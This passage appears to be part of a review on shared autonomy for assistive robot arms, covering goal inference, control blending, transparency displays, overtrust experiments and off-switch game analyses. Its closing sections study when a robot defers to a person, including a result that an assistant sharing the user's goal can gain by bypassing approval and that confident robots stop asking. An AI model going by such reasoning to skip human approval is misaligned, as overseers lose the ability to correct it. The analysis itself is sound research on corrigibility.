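The person can redirect this system by steering, and the software updates 50 times a second. But it assumes that the goal never changes during a task, so old evidence still counts against a new choice. The arm also moves when the person gives no input. In the eating study, it kept returning the fork to a slightly wrong position while participants tried to adjust it by hand. The software had identified the right bite of food but had the wrong location for it, and participants had no way to correct the location.

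**Weighting by entropy.** Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, based the robot's share on the whole belief instead of the leading goal. They use entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are:

H = −Σ P(goal) × log P(goal)

Dividing the entropy H by its largest possible value, log n for n goals, scales it to between 0 (certainty) and 1 (all goals equally likely). The controller then looks for a movement that stays close to both the position the person is commanding and the probable goals. The weight on the person's position equals the scaled entropy, and the goals get the remaining weight. The movement must also stay within speed limits and clear of obstacles. Apart from those limits, this is much like blending with α = 1 − scaled entropy. For the cup at 8/9 and the bottle at 1/9,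 the scaled entropy is about 0.5, and so is α.

Twenty participants used a game controller to pick items from a container holding six possible targets, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The software multiplied the evidence from gaze by the evidence from the joystick, which assumes that the two are independent once the goal is known. People often look where they are steering, so the product may overstate the evidence.

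| | Entropy-weighted | Help near a preset target | Help weighted by distance to all targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per item | 4.40 s | 11.22 s | 24.70 s |
| Distance travelled | 0.47 m | 0.84 m | 2.37 m |
| Feeling of control (1–7) | 5.65 | 5.80 | 3.10 |

The entropy-weighted controller was much faster than the other two, neither of which used confidence in the inferred goal to set the robot's share of control. The study therefore supports having the robot help early based on the goal it infers. It does not show whether entropy is a better measure of confidence than the probability of the leading goal.

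Participants felt about as much in control with the entropy-weighted controller as with the one that helped only near a preset target, although the robot's average share of control was 0.68 with the first and 0.23 with the second. Their feeling of control was a poor guide to how much control they had, as it was with the moving dot that ignored mistaken key presses.

The software needed 2.60 seconds on average to reach 90% confidence in a target. An operator who changes their mind before then meets little resistance. After that, their new input has to outweigh the accumulated evidence, because the controller reduces the weight of each new observation but never discards the old ones. Genua and colleagues did not test what happens when an operator changes their mind mid-reach or wants an item missing from the list.

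An entropy-based weight can also be high when several goals remain possible. If the belief is split evenly between two of six items, the scaled entropy is only 0.39, which gives the robot a weight of 0.61. The robot then pulls strongly towards a point between the two items, although it has not determined which one the person wants.

A person and a robot carrying something together can settle the destination by pushing and pulling, as two people do with a sofa. In *Proactive Robot Control for Collaborative Manipulation Using Human Intent*, Rysbek, Li and colleagues gave a robot arm three roles. As a follower, it works out where the person is heading and goes along. With a soft goal, it pushes towards its own destination but gives way if the person resists enough. With a hard goal, it pushes harder whenever the person disagrees. If the person overpowers it, it slows down and stops.

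Ten participants each carried a tray with the robot 24 times, to one of three places, without speaking. When the robot had a hard goal, the tray ended up there in 78 of 90 trials. When both the robot and the person had soft goals, the tray went to the robot's destination 34 times out of 60 and to the person's 26 times. Phases of agreement or disagreement lasted between 0.9 and 1.6 seconds on average, so disagreements were settled quickly.

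A person can therefore change a soft goal within a second or two, but if the goal is hard, they can only stop the robot. The method also gives more authority to people who push harder. In one trial, the robot inferred the wrong destination because its partner pushed too weakly. People with limited arm strength would often have this problem, so force is a poor way to settle disagreements between a person and an assistive arm.

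The person can also choose the level of help directly by setting α, the weight on the robot's commands. Farhadi and colleagues list explicit instructions from the user as one way to adjust a robot's autonomy, alongside software that adapts to the task or to signs of fatigue. With α at zero, the person can change the goal as fast as they can steer, however confident the software is. But this adds another control for people who already spend much of their time switching modes. A practical compromise might be for the user to set a maximum α once. If that maximum keeps the robot's contribution below the person's strongest command, the software can vary α below it and the person can always steer away.

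### Reaching goals that nobody listed

Zurek and colleagues handle missing goals by checking whether even the best listed goal explains the person's steering. For each goal, the software adds the cost of the person's path so far to the cost of the best way to finish from there, then compares the total with the cost of the best path from the start. If the person has made a large detour for every listed goal, they probably want something else. The software estimates β for each goal from the size of the detour and sets the person's share of control to 1/β, up to a maximum of 1. An estimate of 4 gives them a quarter of the control, and an estimate of 1 or less gives them full control.

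Eleven people tested this method on a simulated arm, using a keyboard. When they moved toward a goal that was not on the software's list, or poured from a cup, a task the software had not learned, the method performed about as well as no assistance. Ordinary blending required more key presses and left the arm further from the intended path. It scored better on smoothness in the pouring task, apparently because it moved the arm smoothly to the wrong place and kept people from pouring. After five demonstrations of each task, the software could help with both.

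The method may fail people who steer very unsteadily. Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that an operator heading for a listed goal with extremely noisy commands can look like someone attempting a new task. The arm would then withdraw its help. Someone with a severe tremor, who most needs that help, might therefore get the least of it.

Jonnavittula and Losey's software relies on people repeating the tasks that matter to them. It records how a person performs a task, such as opening a drawer, and learns to recognise and continue the same movement. A separate network checks whether the current movement resembles any recorded before, and if it does not, the person keeps control. Ten participants reached for a cup and opened a drawer nine times each, and after six demonstrations the robot could recognise the task and take the lead. This would suit fetching medicine that a person takes every morning,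 but someone who needs painkillers only twice a year would probably never fetch them often enough for the robot to learn the task.

Large language models can suggest goals that nobody has demonstrated. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026) give a model a description of the scene and have it list goals the person might want to achieve, such as opening the oven. The model updates the list as the task goes on, so "put food in the oven" can appear once the oven is open. The software groups proposals that mean the same thing and keeps sampling until no more than 5% of the proposals are for goals suggested only once. It then drops those goals and gives each remaining goal an initial probability according to how often the model proposed it.

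This system gives the person an unusual amount of control. The arm provides no help until one goal has a probability above 0.8, and even then α is only 0.1. The person alone opens and closes the gripper. If the person steers more than 90 degrees away from the direction of the robot's help for every proposed goal, the robot returns full control to them.

With this method, twelve participants succeeded about as often and as fast as without help, but spent less time steering. Eleven preferred it to direct control and to two other assistance methods. One of those two assistance methods let participants say their goal aloud, but some complained that it "often resisted their inputs".

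However, a language model tends to list common goals. If a person wants something odd, such as putting the sponge in the microwave, the model may propose it only once or not at all, and the software will leave it out. The 90-degree check would not catch this if the unlisted object stood next to a listed one, because the person would be pushing in nearly the expected direction. At α = 0.1 this hardly matters, since the person can easily steer away. Raising α would save people more effort, but would also make it harder for them to steer away when their goal is missing from the list.

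A robot can also infer what the operator wants without a list of immediate goals. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Shared Control Framework for Mobile Robots with Planning-Level Intention Prediction* that choosing among a few goals ignores any intention the designer did not model. Their wheeled robot predicts a cone-shaped area into which the operator is likely to steer next, and replans its route through that area. With ten participants, this cut the time people spent steering by 60.4% compared with direct control. The operator can add stops along the way without specifying them beforehand, but the robot still needs a map and a final destination in advance. Predicting an area on a floor plan is also much simpler than predicting how someone wants to grasp and turn a medicine box.

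### Detours and changes of mind

A robot can infer the wrong goal, even when the right one is on its list, because its software has a wrong model of how the person moves. Jonnavittula and Losey give the example of one user who steers straight for a coffee cup and another who takes a longer route to avoid obstacles. If the model is based on straight-line movement, the software treats the second user's detour as evidence that they want whatever lies in that direction. In Javdani and colleagues' first study, participants who preferred ordinary blending often steered against the planning method's help, which suggests that the robot was following a different strategy from theirs. Learning from a person's own movements addresses this problem if those movements are consistent enough.

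A change of mind causes a similar error. If someone steers towards the cup and then decides on the bottle, a model that assumes a fixed goal has to treat some of their pushes as noise, even though none was a mistake. The more pushes they made towards the cup, the longer the software takes to switch its estimate to the bottle.

Fu and colleagues limit this by capping the probability of any goal at 0.95, or odds of 19 to 1. If each push towards the bottle counts 2 to 1 in its favour, five pushes are enough to make it the more likely goal, however long the person had been heading for the cup. A lower cap would let people change course faster, but an unsteady hand would also change the robot's inferred goal more easily. The joystick signal alone cannot show whether a sideways push is a slip or a new decision.

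### When the robot's help shapes the person's steering

The robot's assistance can also bias its estimate of the person's goal. Some systems simplify the calculation by considering only where the arm started and where it is now. Because the robot has helped move the arm towards the goal it inferred, that movement then counts as evidence that the inference was correct. Javdani and colleagues describe this as positive feedback and avoid it by updating the robot's belief only from the person's joystick input.

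This removes the direct loop, but people also respond to the robot's movement. One participant who preferred the planning method let the arm do most of the task and gave only small corrections. In Jonnavittula and Losey's study, a participant said that "by the end I didn't provide any assistance" and the robot still went the right way. This is convenient when the robot infers the right goal, but an arm that has learned to expect little steering also gets little evidence when the person wants something different. Jonnavittula and Losey acknowledge that their method does not account for people adapting in this way.

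Some researchers build this adaptation into the robot's plans. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017) models the person as having beliefs about the robot's goal. In its example, a user clearing a table steers towards the left-hand bottle, which the software rates as the worse choice. Javdani and colleagues describe related work in which the robot estimates how readily a person will adapt and guides them towards higher-scoring goals.

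This may be reasonable if the person only wants a clear table and does not mind which bottle goes first. If they want the left-hand bottle because they are thirsty, the robot is using their willingness to cooperate to change their decision, and whoever wrote the scoring rule has chosen for them. The joystick record would look much the same in both cases, because people stop pushing against the arm whether they agree with it or give in. To tell the difference, the robot would have to show which goal it has inferred, or ask the person.

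## Telling people what the robot believes, can do and cannot do

A screen beside the kitchen table could draw a box around the cup as soon as the arm's software rates the cup as the most likely goal. A person who wants their medicine would then see the mistake before the arm's movement shows whether it is heading for the cup or the medicine box. Engineers call this transparency, which means giving people usable information about what a robot believes, intends, can do and cannot do. It supports a person's authority only if it helps them make a decision they can still carry out.

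### What each kind of information is for

If people know which goal the robot has inferred, they can decide whether to keep steering. When a box marks the cup as the inferred goal, someone who wants the cup can let the arm finish, while someone who wants the medicine can steer away or stop the arm. No one is better placed to check the robot's inference, because the goal is their own.

People can better decide whether to let a robot arm proceed when they know what it will do next. If they know it is about to swing left around a bottle, they can first move a laptop out of the way, or hold the arm back until a child has walked past.

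Knowing what the robot can and cannot do matters earlier, when a person decides whether to give it a task and how closely to watch it. An arm that cannot detect how full a cup is may be good enough for cold water but not for hot tea.

A robot arm that shows the right goal may still knock a bottle off the table on the way there, and one that plans a safe path to a jug may still be too weak to lift it.

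*What Is My Robot Thinking?* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) draws on a 2014 framework that organises transparency around situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on around them. At the first level, perception, the person knows what the robot is doing and what its goal is. At the second, comprehension, they also know why, and at the third, projection, they can foresee what will happen next. For the kitchen arm, the corresponding messages might be "the target is the cup", "because you pushed left three times" and "the hand will pass close to the bottle".

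When a robot infers its goals, even the simplest of these messages contains a guess about the person. "The target is the cup" describes the robot's plan accurately, but the person may know that the guess behind it is wrong. A designer could also provide all three levels for the cup without mentioning that the arm cannot fetch medicine.

### Showing the inferred goal

Belsare and colleagues tested whether people steer an assistive arm better when they know which goal it has inferred. Twenty-five participants from a university campus used a game controller to move a Kinova arm. In one task, they put sports drinks and mustard bottles on two shelves. In the other, more cluttered task, they picked three of six items and put them in the right recycling bins.

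The arm used ordinary confidence-based blending. The researchers kept this controller fixed and changed only the feedback:

- **Sparse visual feedback** was a box around the most likely object, shown on a tablet.
- **Rich visual feedback** put a box around every possible object, each with a name, a confidence score and a colour between red and green.
- **Sparse spoken feedback** named the inferred object through headphones whenever it changed.
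- **Rich spoken feedback** gave the confidence for each object above 40%, for example 60% for the bottle.

Participants also did both tasks with the same help but no feedback, and with no help at all.

All four kinds of feedback increased the share of time that the robot's inferred goal matched the participant's assigned goal. They also reduced how often the inferred goal changed during a trial, which the researchers used as a measure of corrections. None of the four did significantly better than the others on either measure, so showing the robot's full belief had no consistent benefit over showing only its inferred goal.

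The software was identical in every condition, so the improvement must have come from the participants. Belsare and colleagues attribute it to how people adjusted their joystick movements in response to the feedback. People who can see that the arm has selected the wrong object can exaggerate their steering until it selects the right one.

Feedback had less effect on trust. In the recycling task, the average trust rating rose from 4.56 to 5.52 out of 7 with sparse visual feedback, the only significant increase in either task. In the shelving task, trust also rose with the same display, from 4.40 to 5.28, but this increase was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. When participants compared the two channels directly at the end, they said they understood and trusted the robot more with visual than with spoken feedback.

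Their preferences depended on the task:

| Preferred version | Shelving | Recycling |
|---|---|---|
| Rich visual feedback | 52% | 16% |
| Sparse visual feedback | 24% | 48% |
| Sparse spoken feedback | 12% | 16% |
| Rich spoken feedback | 0% | 8% |
| Help without feedback | 8% | 4% |
| No help | 4% | 8% |

One participant liked seeing the confidence scores while filling the shelves, but said of the recycling task, "I did not even look at the labels or the numbers." People can choose when to look at a screen, but spoken messages arrive while they are busy steering. Long spoken messages were especially unpopular when the inferred goal kept changing. A few people preferred short spoken messages because they could keep their eyes on the arm.

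The study has two gaps that matter for decision authority. It measured how much people trusted the robot, but not whether they trusted it more when it was right than when it was wrong. It also used only objects that the researchers had trained the object detector to recognise.

At the kitchen table, where the medicine box is missing from the goal set, the sparse display would outline the cup. The person would see that the arm had made a mistake, but wouldn't know that steering could not correct it. The rich display would mark the cup and the bottle, and the person could notice that the medicine box was unmarked before touching the joystick. The list of possible goals may therefore be worth showing before the meal, even if the probabilities are not.

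### Showing the goal through movement

People who watch a screen have to look away from the arm. The arm can also show its goal by the way it moves, which engineers call legible motion. The shortest path to an object often doesn't make the goal clear early on. If a cup and a bottle stand close together, a straight reach looks the same for both until the hand has almost arrived. An arm that first swings out to the side of the cup away from the bottle makes its goal clear much sooner.

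Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, brought this idea into shared autonomy. Many times a second, their software compares possible movements and scores each one for legibility:

legibility = log P(movement | inferred goal) − log P(movement | most similar other goal)

The probabilities come from the model of steering that the software already uses to infer the person's goal. A movement equally likely for the cup and the bottle scores 0, and one four times as likely for the cup scores log 4, or about 1.4. The software multiplies this score by a weight and adds it to a measure of how close the movement brings the arm to the goal. If the weight is zero, the arm takes the shortest path.

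Liu and colleagues first had 20 people steer a dot towards one of two neighbouring targets on a screen. Halfway through each trial, the program paused and participants had to say which target the software had inferred. With the shortest path, they answered correctly in 54% of trials, close to the 50% expected from guessing. With a medium weight on legibility they were right in 96% of trials, and with a high weight in 99%, and they also pushed the joystick less.

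Fifteen people then used a real arm to reach for one of two boxes 8 cm apart. Legible motion cut their joystick effort by 27% and raised their rating of how intuitive the arm was from 5.08 to 8.25 out of 10. Legible reaches took 11.1 seconds on average, compared with 9.9 for the shortest path. Some people in the simulation found the highest legibility setting too assertive.

Liu and colleagues did not test what happens when the robot is confident and wrong. They warn that legible motion could make such a mistake more obvious but also harder for the user to resist. Resisting is harder because their arbitration rule cuts the person's share of control from 60% to as little as 20% as the robot grows confident and approaches the goal. At 20%, which corresponds to a blending weight of 0.8, the person can barely turn the arm, and this is also when the arm reveals its goal most assertively.

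Letting go of the joystick does not help either, because the robot then takes full control. This is convenient for someone who agrees with the robot's goal, but a person who lets go in surprise on seeing the arm head for the wrong object gives the robot control of the rest of the movement.

Legible motion also distinguishes only between goals on the list. Suppose the cup is to the left of the bottle, and the medicine box, which is not on the list, is further left. To show that it is reaching for the cup, the arm swings left, away from the bottle and towards the medicine. The person who wants the medicine would take this as confirmation that the arm is reaching for it.

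### Showing the goal through resistance

A robot can also communicate by being easier to move in some directions than in others. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field*, programmed an arm to behave as though springs and dampers were attached to it. While the software is unsure of the goal, it adds only drag, in proportion to:

d₁ − d₂ × cos θ

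Here θ is the angle between the direction the person steers and the direction the robot has inferred. The researchers set d₁ to 2, and d₂ grows with the robot's confidence. When d₂ is 1, the drag is 1 if the person steers in the robot's direction, 2 at right angles to it and 3 directly against it. Once confidence passes a threshold, the software replaces the drag with a spring-like pull that is strongest when the person and the robot agree.

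Twelve participants, nine of them with a background in robotics, used this system to pick up stationery from a desk. They controlled it with both a game controller and a haptic device, which lets the operator feel forces through the hand. In some trials they kept to one item, while in others they switched to another item or went back and forth when they heard a sound. The researchers measured disagreement as the difference in direction between the participant's commands and the robot's.

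Ordinary shared autonomy did not reduce disagreement compared with no help, and it increased disagreement when participants went back and forth. The added resistance and pull reduced disagreement and shortened the task, and ten of the twelve participants preferred this version. The study covers changes of mind, which most research on shared autonomy leaves out, although the participants changed course on cue.

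Disagreement falls when the robot follows the person, but also when the person gives in to the robot. Participants said they adjusted their steering to the robot's cues, so at least some of the agreement came from people adapting to the robot. A screen that shows the wrong goal doesn't make the joystick harder to use, but resistance based on the wrong goal slows the movement that would correct it. This is a serious drawback for someone whose hand tires quickly. Drag is the safer of the two signals because it does not move the arm by itself, and a designer could limit it to what the user can comfortably overcome.

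### Showing what the robot cannot do

When a robot fails at a task, people can't always tell why. If its arm reaches for a cup, stops and draws back, the cup may be too heavy, the battery may be flat, or the robot may be waiting for permission. The person needs to respond differently in each case.

Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018), in *Expressing Robot Incapability*, designed movements that show both what a robot is attempting and why it cannot succeed. The hand stays where it got stuck, while the elbow, shoulder and base imitate the movement the hand would have made. If a cup is too heavy to lift, the robot keeps hold of it and repeatedly raises its elbow, as if straining.

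In the main study, 120 people watched videos of a robot failing at one of five tasks, such as opening a locked cabinet or pushing a shelf that would not move. Half saw the new movements, and the other half saw the robot repeat the failed action. Among those who saw the new movements, 95% ranked the correct task first, compared with 60% of those who saw the repeated failures. They also ranked the correct cause higher among five possible causes, at an average of 1.98 compared with 3.02, and were more willing to help the robot and work with it again.

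This method covers only a small share of failures. It works when the hand cannot move an object any further, but it cannot show a problem with grasping or seeing. The person also cannot tell whether the cup is too heavy or the robot too weak, though they would lift the cup themselves either way. Most importantly, the method works only if the robot detects that it is stuck. An arm without medicine on its list detects no failure when it reaches for the cup instead.

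A warning before the task would often be more useful than a good display of failure. *Knowing Their Limits* (Carnegie Mellon University Robotics Institute, September 2026) describes a monitor that alerts the operator when a humanoid robot may be unable to stop safely. A humanoid needs power to balance, so it can fall on someone if the operator cuts the power. The researchers used simulations to find situations where stopping is risky, such as when the robot is on a slippery floor or holding an object. The warning lets the operator move the robot to a better place before stopping becomes urgent.

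### Confidence scores and explanations

When a screen shows "cup, 89%", the 89% is how likely the cup is compared with only the other goals on the robot's list. It can be just as high when the person wants something that isn't on the list, such as the medicine. Most people will probably take it to mean, wrongly, that the robot is right about nine times out of ten.

A high score for the goal also doesn't measure whether the robot can do the task. Software may assign a 95% probability to someone wanting the jug without having any estimate of its weight. Designers could help people avoid confusing the two by labelling them separately, for example as "you want the jug" and "I may not be able to lift it".

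*Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (2025) proposes that transparency, together with a robot's awareness of the people around it, can turn blind trust into justified trust. It suggests that large language models could help by generating explanations people understand. But explanations that are easy to understand can still mislead. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendations, whether right or wrong. People working with the AI were no more accurate when they saw explanations than when they saw only its answer and its confidence.

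How much transparency helps depends largely on how easily people can check what they are told. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with doing the task alone. This fits the results for robot arms fairly well. A person can quickly check whether "cup" is what they want, but can't easily check a robot's claim that it can carry a full pan of soup across the kitchen. Transparency about the robot's goal should therefore be more reliable than transparency about its abilities, unless the person can safely test the robot first, perhaps with a pan of cold water.

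Robots that run on large language models make this problem harder. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a systematic review of such robots, finds that language models often worsen overtrust, which is trust that exceeds what a system can do. It attributes this to weaknesses such as invented facts and inconsistent reasoning. A language model can give a fluent account of why the arm chose the cup even if a separate program chose it for other reasons. A short message taken directly from the controller, such as the name of the inferred goal, is less impressive but easier to verify.

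### Trusting a robot that has just failed

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. It can lead people to act on wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the system did not point it out. Researchers demonstrated this bias with a robot in a staged fire.

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Robinette, Li and colleagues had a robot guide people to a room and then offer to guide them out of the building. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies, Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the set-up. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, which had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side. With some volunteers, it went into the wrong room and drove in circles before finding the right one. The researchers then closed the door and filled the hallway with artificial smoke,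 which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building rather than to the marked doorway they had come in through.

All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, although it had guided half of them badly a few minutes earlier. The team also ran smaller studies in which an experimenter told people that the robot had broken down, and others in which the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit. Robinette gave the combined figures in R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016). Of 42 participants, 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it for instructions and three used the marked exit.

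Following the robot was sometimes reasonable. Smoke filled the hallway people had entered through, and a robot built for evacuations might well know a better way out. The volunteers, mostly students, may also have guessed that a university would not put them in real danger. These reasons do less to explain the dark room case, in which most people still did not leave by the route they knew.

The researchers suggest that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. Evidence for the effect of time pressure is mixed. It may depend on the task, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on automation bias among pathologists. The robot's label probably mattered too. Several participants later said they had followed the robot because of its sign, which lit up during the evacuation. The researchers write that people seemed "willing to believe in the stated purpose of the robot"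 even after seeing its mistakes, as quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*

*Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017), the source of that detail about the sign, reports a similar effect without an emergency. The researchers placed a robot outside a locked university dormitory and had it ask people to let it in. Three of 16 people who were alone did so. When the robot carried a box of cookies and the name of an invented delivery company, 16 of 21 did. A label states what a robot is for and implies what it can do, and both experiments suggest that people accept such statements with little checking.

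Spoken reasons can have the same effect. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, ran an online simulation in which a robot first led people on a pointless detour and then, during an emergency, pointed one way while a crowd ran the other. About 60 people received each message:

| What the robot told people | Share who followed it |
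|---|---|
| No message | 12% |
| An invitation to follow | 22% |
| An invitation, "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| An invitation, "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| An invitation, "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

Only the last two messages made people significantly more likely to follow the robot than no message did, so the study does not establish that an empty reason works. The most persuasive message, that the robot knew "the closest exit", is more troubling. It nearly quadrupled compliance, but the two exits were equally far away, so people who followed the robot for that reason gained nothing. A longer explanation persuaded no more people than a short one and added about 7.5 seconds to the evacuation.

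In this simulation, most people ignored a robot that had made mistakes and gave them no reason to follow it, whereas everyone in the main experiment in the building followed the robot. These studies don't show which result is closer to how people would treat a robot at home. A kitchen is usually calmer than a fire emergency, and people get to know their own robot over months.

People can come to trust a robot too much as they get used to it. In *The Development of Overtrust*, Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021) asked 110 people to imagine going on safari for four weeks while a robot fed their cat. Each day they could go on an exciting trip or make a dull drive to check that the cat had eaten. As the robot kept working, their trust rose quickly and they checked less often. In the fourth week it failed three days in a row, and the cat died if they had not checked. Demonstrations of the robot's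 skills and other people's reports had little lasting effect compared with participants' own good experience.

The effect of a warning on the first day is therefore likely to fade, even if the user understood it. A warning would work better at the moment of risk, for example when the arm first reaches towards a steaming cup. Warnings also have to be rare enough that people still notice them.

Correcting a robot takes effort, which also encourages people to leave its mistakes alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work. Someone who must push a joystick for several seconds to correct a robot arm has a stronger reason to accept its mistake, particularly if the wrong object is nearly as good as the right one.

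Some researchers have responded by giving robots less authority. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) cites overtrust as one reason for evacuation robots to stay out of people's way rather than direct them to exits. Robinette suggested that "robots need to be able to tell people when they should not be trusted". That would help with limits that a robot can detect, such as a low battery or a blocked camera, but not with an error that its software counts as a success.

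### When information does not give people control

Participants in the study by Belsare and colleagues could use what the screen showed them because they had time to react, another object to steer towards and enough influence over the arm to reach it. Outside the laboratory, people may lack one or more of these.

People often have little time to correct a robot. A reach in Liu and colleagues' study took about ten seconds, so a person who recognised the wrong goal halfway through had about five seconds to correct it. If the arm's mistake becomes visible only when its elbow touches the bottle, the person cannot prevent the spill. A designer can give people more time by slowing the arm whenever the inferred goal changes and keeping it slow until the new goal has been on the screen for a second or two.

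The person may also have no other way to get the task done. If the screen correctly shows that the arm cannot handle medicine, but the caregiver left an hour ago, the person understands the limit and still has no medicine. Had they seen the same message that morning, they could have asked the caregiver to leave the tablets within reach. Information about limits in particular is most useful before the person comes to depend on the robot.

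In other cases people know what they want and have time to act, but the controls do not let them. At a blending weight of 0.8, even a perfect display of the robot's goal does not let the person stop the arm from going to the wrong place. Designers who add a display should also check that users can steer away from any goal it shows with the strength they have at the end of a long day.

A display can also make people trust the robot more without helping them judge when it is right. Average trust ratings cannot reveal this, because they may rise equally for good and bad help. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* argues that tests must measure both how often people catch errors and how often they leave correct output alone. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes a measure of automation bias that counts the cases in which a wrong output leads someone to change a judgement that was initially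 right.

Researchers could adapt both ideas to a robot arm. Participants would privately write down which object they wanted, and the researchers would set the robot to infer the wrong one in some trials. They would count how often people ended up with the wrong object and how often they fought against correct help. A good display should reduce both numbers. Neither Belsare and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues ran such a test, so their results show that people can read the robot's goal, but not how well they resist a confident mistake.

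Transparency can even leave the user worse off when others assign blame. If the arm knocks over the bottle, a log might show that the word "cup" was on the screen for four seconds and that the user did nothing, and a relative could fairly ask why. But the user may have been looking at the arm instead of the screen, or pushing as hard as they could against a command four times as strong as their own. If the arm had waited for a yes before it moved, four seconds would have been enough time for the user to prevent the accident.

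## When a robot should act on its guess, ask or wait

Whether a robot should act on its guess or leave the choice to the person depends on its confidence in the guess, how reliably the person answers and how serious a mistake would be. A robotic arm that waited for approval before every movement would rarely knock over a bottle, but its user would have to answer questions throughout breakfast. If the arm never asked, the user would be spared that effort, but it would sometimes put milk in tea that they drink black.

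### Why a robot gains by letting the person choose

An assistance game is a model in which a person and a robot work towards the same goal, but only the person knows the goal. The robot does well only if the person gets what they want, so it has to treat the person's behaviour as evidence of the goal. These games can be large. *The Oversight Game* (2025) mentions AssistanceZero, a system that gives effective help in the building game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

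Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, used a very simple game of this kind to study whether a robot would let someone switch it off. The robot is considering a single action, and U is the value of that action to the person. It has three moves:

- It can act at once, which yields U.
- It can propose the action and wait. The person then lets it go ahead, which yields U, or switches it off, which yields 0.
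- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.

The robot doesn't know U, only how likely each value is. If it decides alone, it should act when the expected value of U is above zero and otherwise do nothing, which yields max(E[U], 0). If it waits for a person who always chooses what is better for them, the action goes ahead only when U is positive, which yields E[max(U, 0)]. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0, so its average is at least as large as either alternative:

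E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks that the action might help and might also harm.

Suppose a robot arm has set down a cup of tea and could add milk. Adding milk is worth +2 to the person if they want it and −3 if they don't, because someone will have to make another cup. The software estimates a 0.7 probability that they want it.

- Acting yields 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × (−3) = 0.5.
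- Deferring yields 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 = 1.4.

The difference of 0.9 is the average loss that the person prevents by saying no.

People also mishear questions and press the wrong button. If the person answers wrongly with probability q, whether or not they want milk, deferring yields:

0.7 × (1 − q) × 2 + 0.3 × q × (−3) = 1.4 − 2.3q

This value drops below 0.5 once q passes about 0.39. If the interruption lowers the person's utility by 0.3, deferring stops being worthwhile at a q of about 0.26. If it lowers their utility by 0.9, deferring gains nothing even with someone who never makes a mistake. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) similarly simplifies the game to the probability that the person prefers the action and the probability that they choose rationally.

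The robot's confidence matters as much as the person's reliability. With the same payoffs and no cost for asking, the figures change as follows:

| Probability that the person wants milk | Value of acting | Value of deferring if the person never errs | Error rate at which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.40 | 39% |
| 0.90 | 1.50 | 1.80 | 14% |
| 0.99 | 1.95 | 1.98 | 1.5% |

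Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the same pattern for a robot whose belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Compared with the robot's best alternative, waiting gains:

σ² × (average rise in the chance of approval per unit of U) − |μ| × (probability that the person corrects the robot)

The first term grows with uncertainty, and the second grows as the robot's best guess moves away from zero, because a mistaken correction is then worse.

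### What happens when the robot becomes confident

A robot that defers only because it is unsure will stop deferring once it is sure enough or judges the person unreliable enough. Sometimes anyone would want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. They add that the same argument would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

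An assistive arm may not be able to tell a tremor from poor judgement. If its software estimates a person's reliability from how directly they steer, the arm will defer less to someone with a tremor, even if they know what they want.

The robot's confidence is no safer as a guide to when it should ask. An arm whose goal set is missing the medicine box can be wrongly sure that the person wants the cup. By the arithmetic above, it is then likely to stop asking just when a question would help most.

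A robot that doubted everything would be easy to correct but would get little done, so designers can't solve this by maximizing its doubt. In the model, the robot achieves most when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has, and excess doubt reduces its performance more when it has many actions to choose from.

The game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version its code fits. Each version and each kind of code is equally likely.

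| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person's best policy is to say yes only on version 2.0, for an average of 1. The pair do better, with an average of 1.75, if the assistant asks only about the newer code and runs the older code without asking, because the older code's worst result is mild. So an assistant can have a reason to bypass a person even when it shares their goal and they are perfectly rational.

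Giving the person more information doesn't reliably fix this, and Garber and colleagues prove that it can even make it optimal for the assistant to defer less. But if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, the person can safely make every decision. In this example, the assistant would only need one sentence to say which version the code fits. A robot arm can rarely pass on everything its cameras record, but it can report the most important fact, such as that the cup is already full.

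### Obedience and the right of veto

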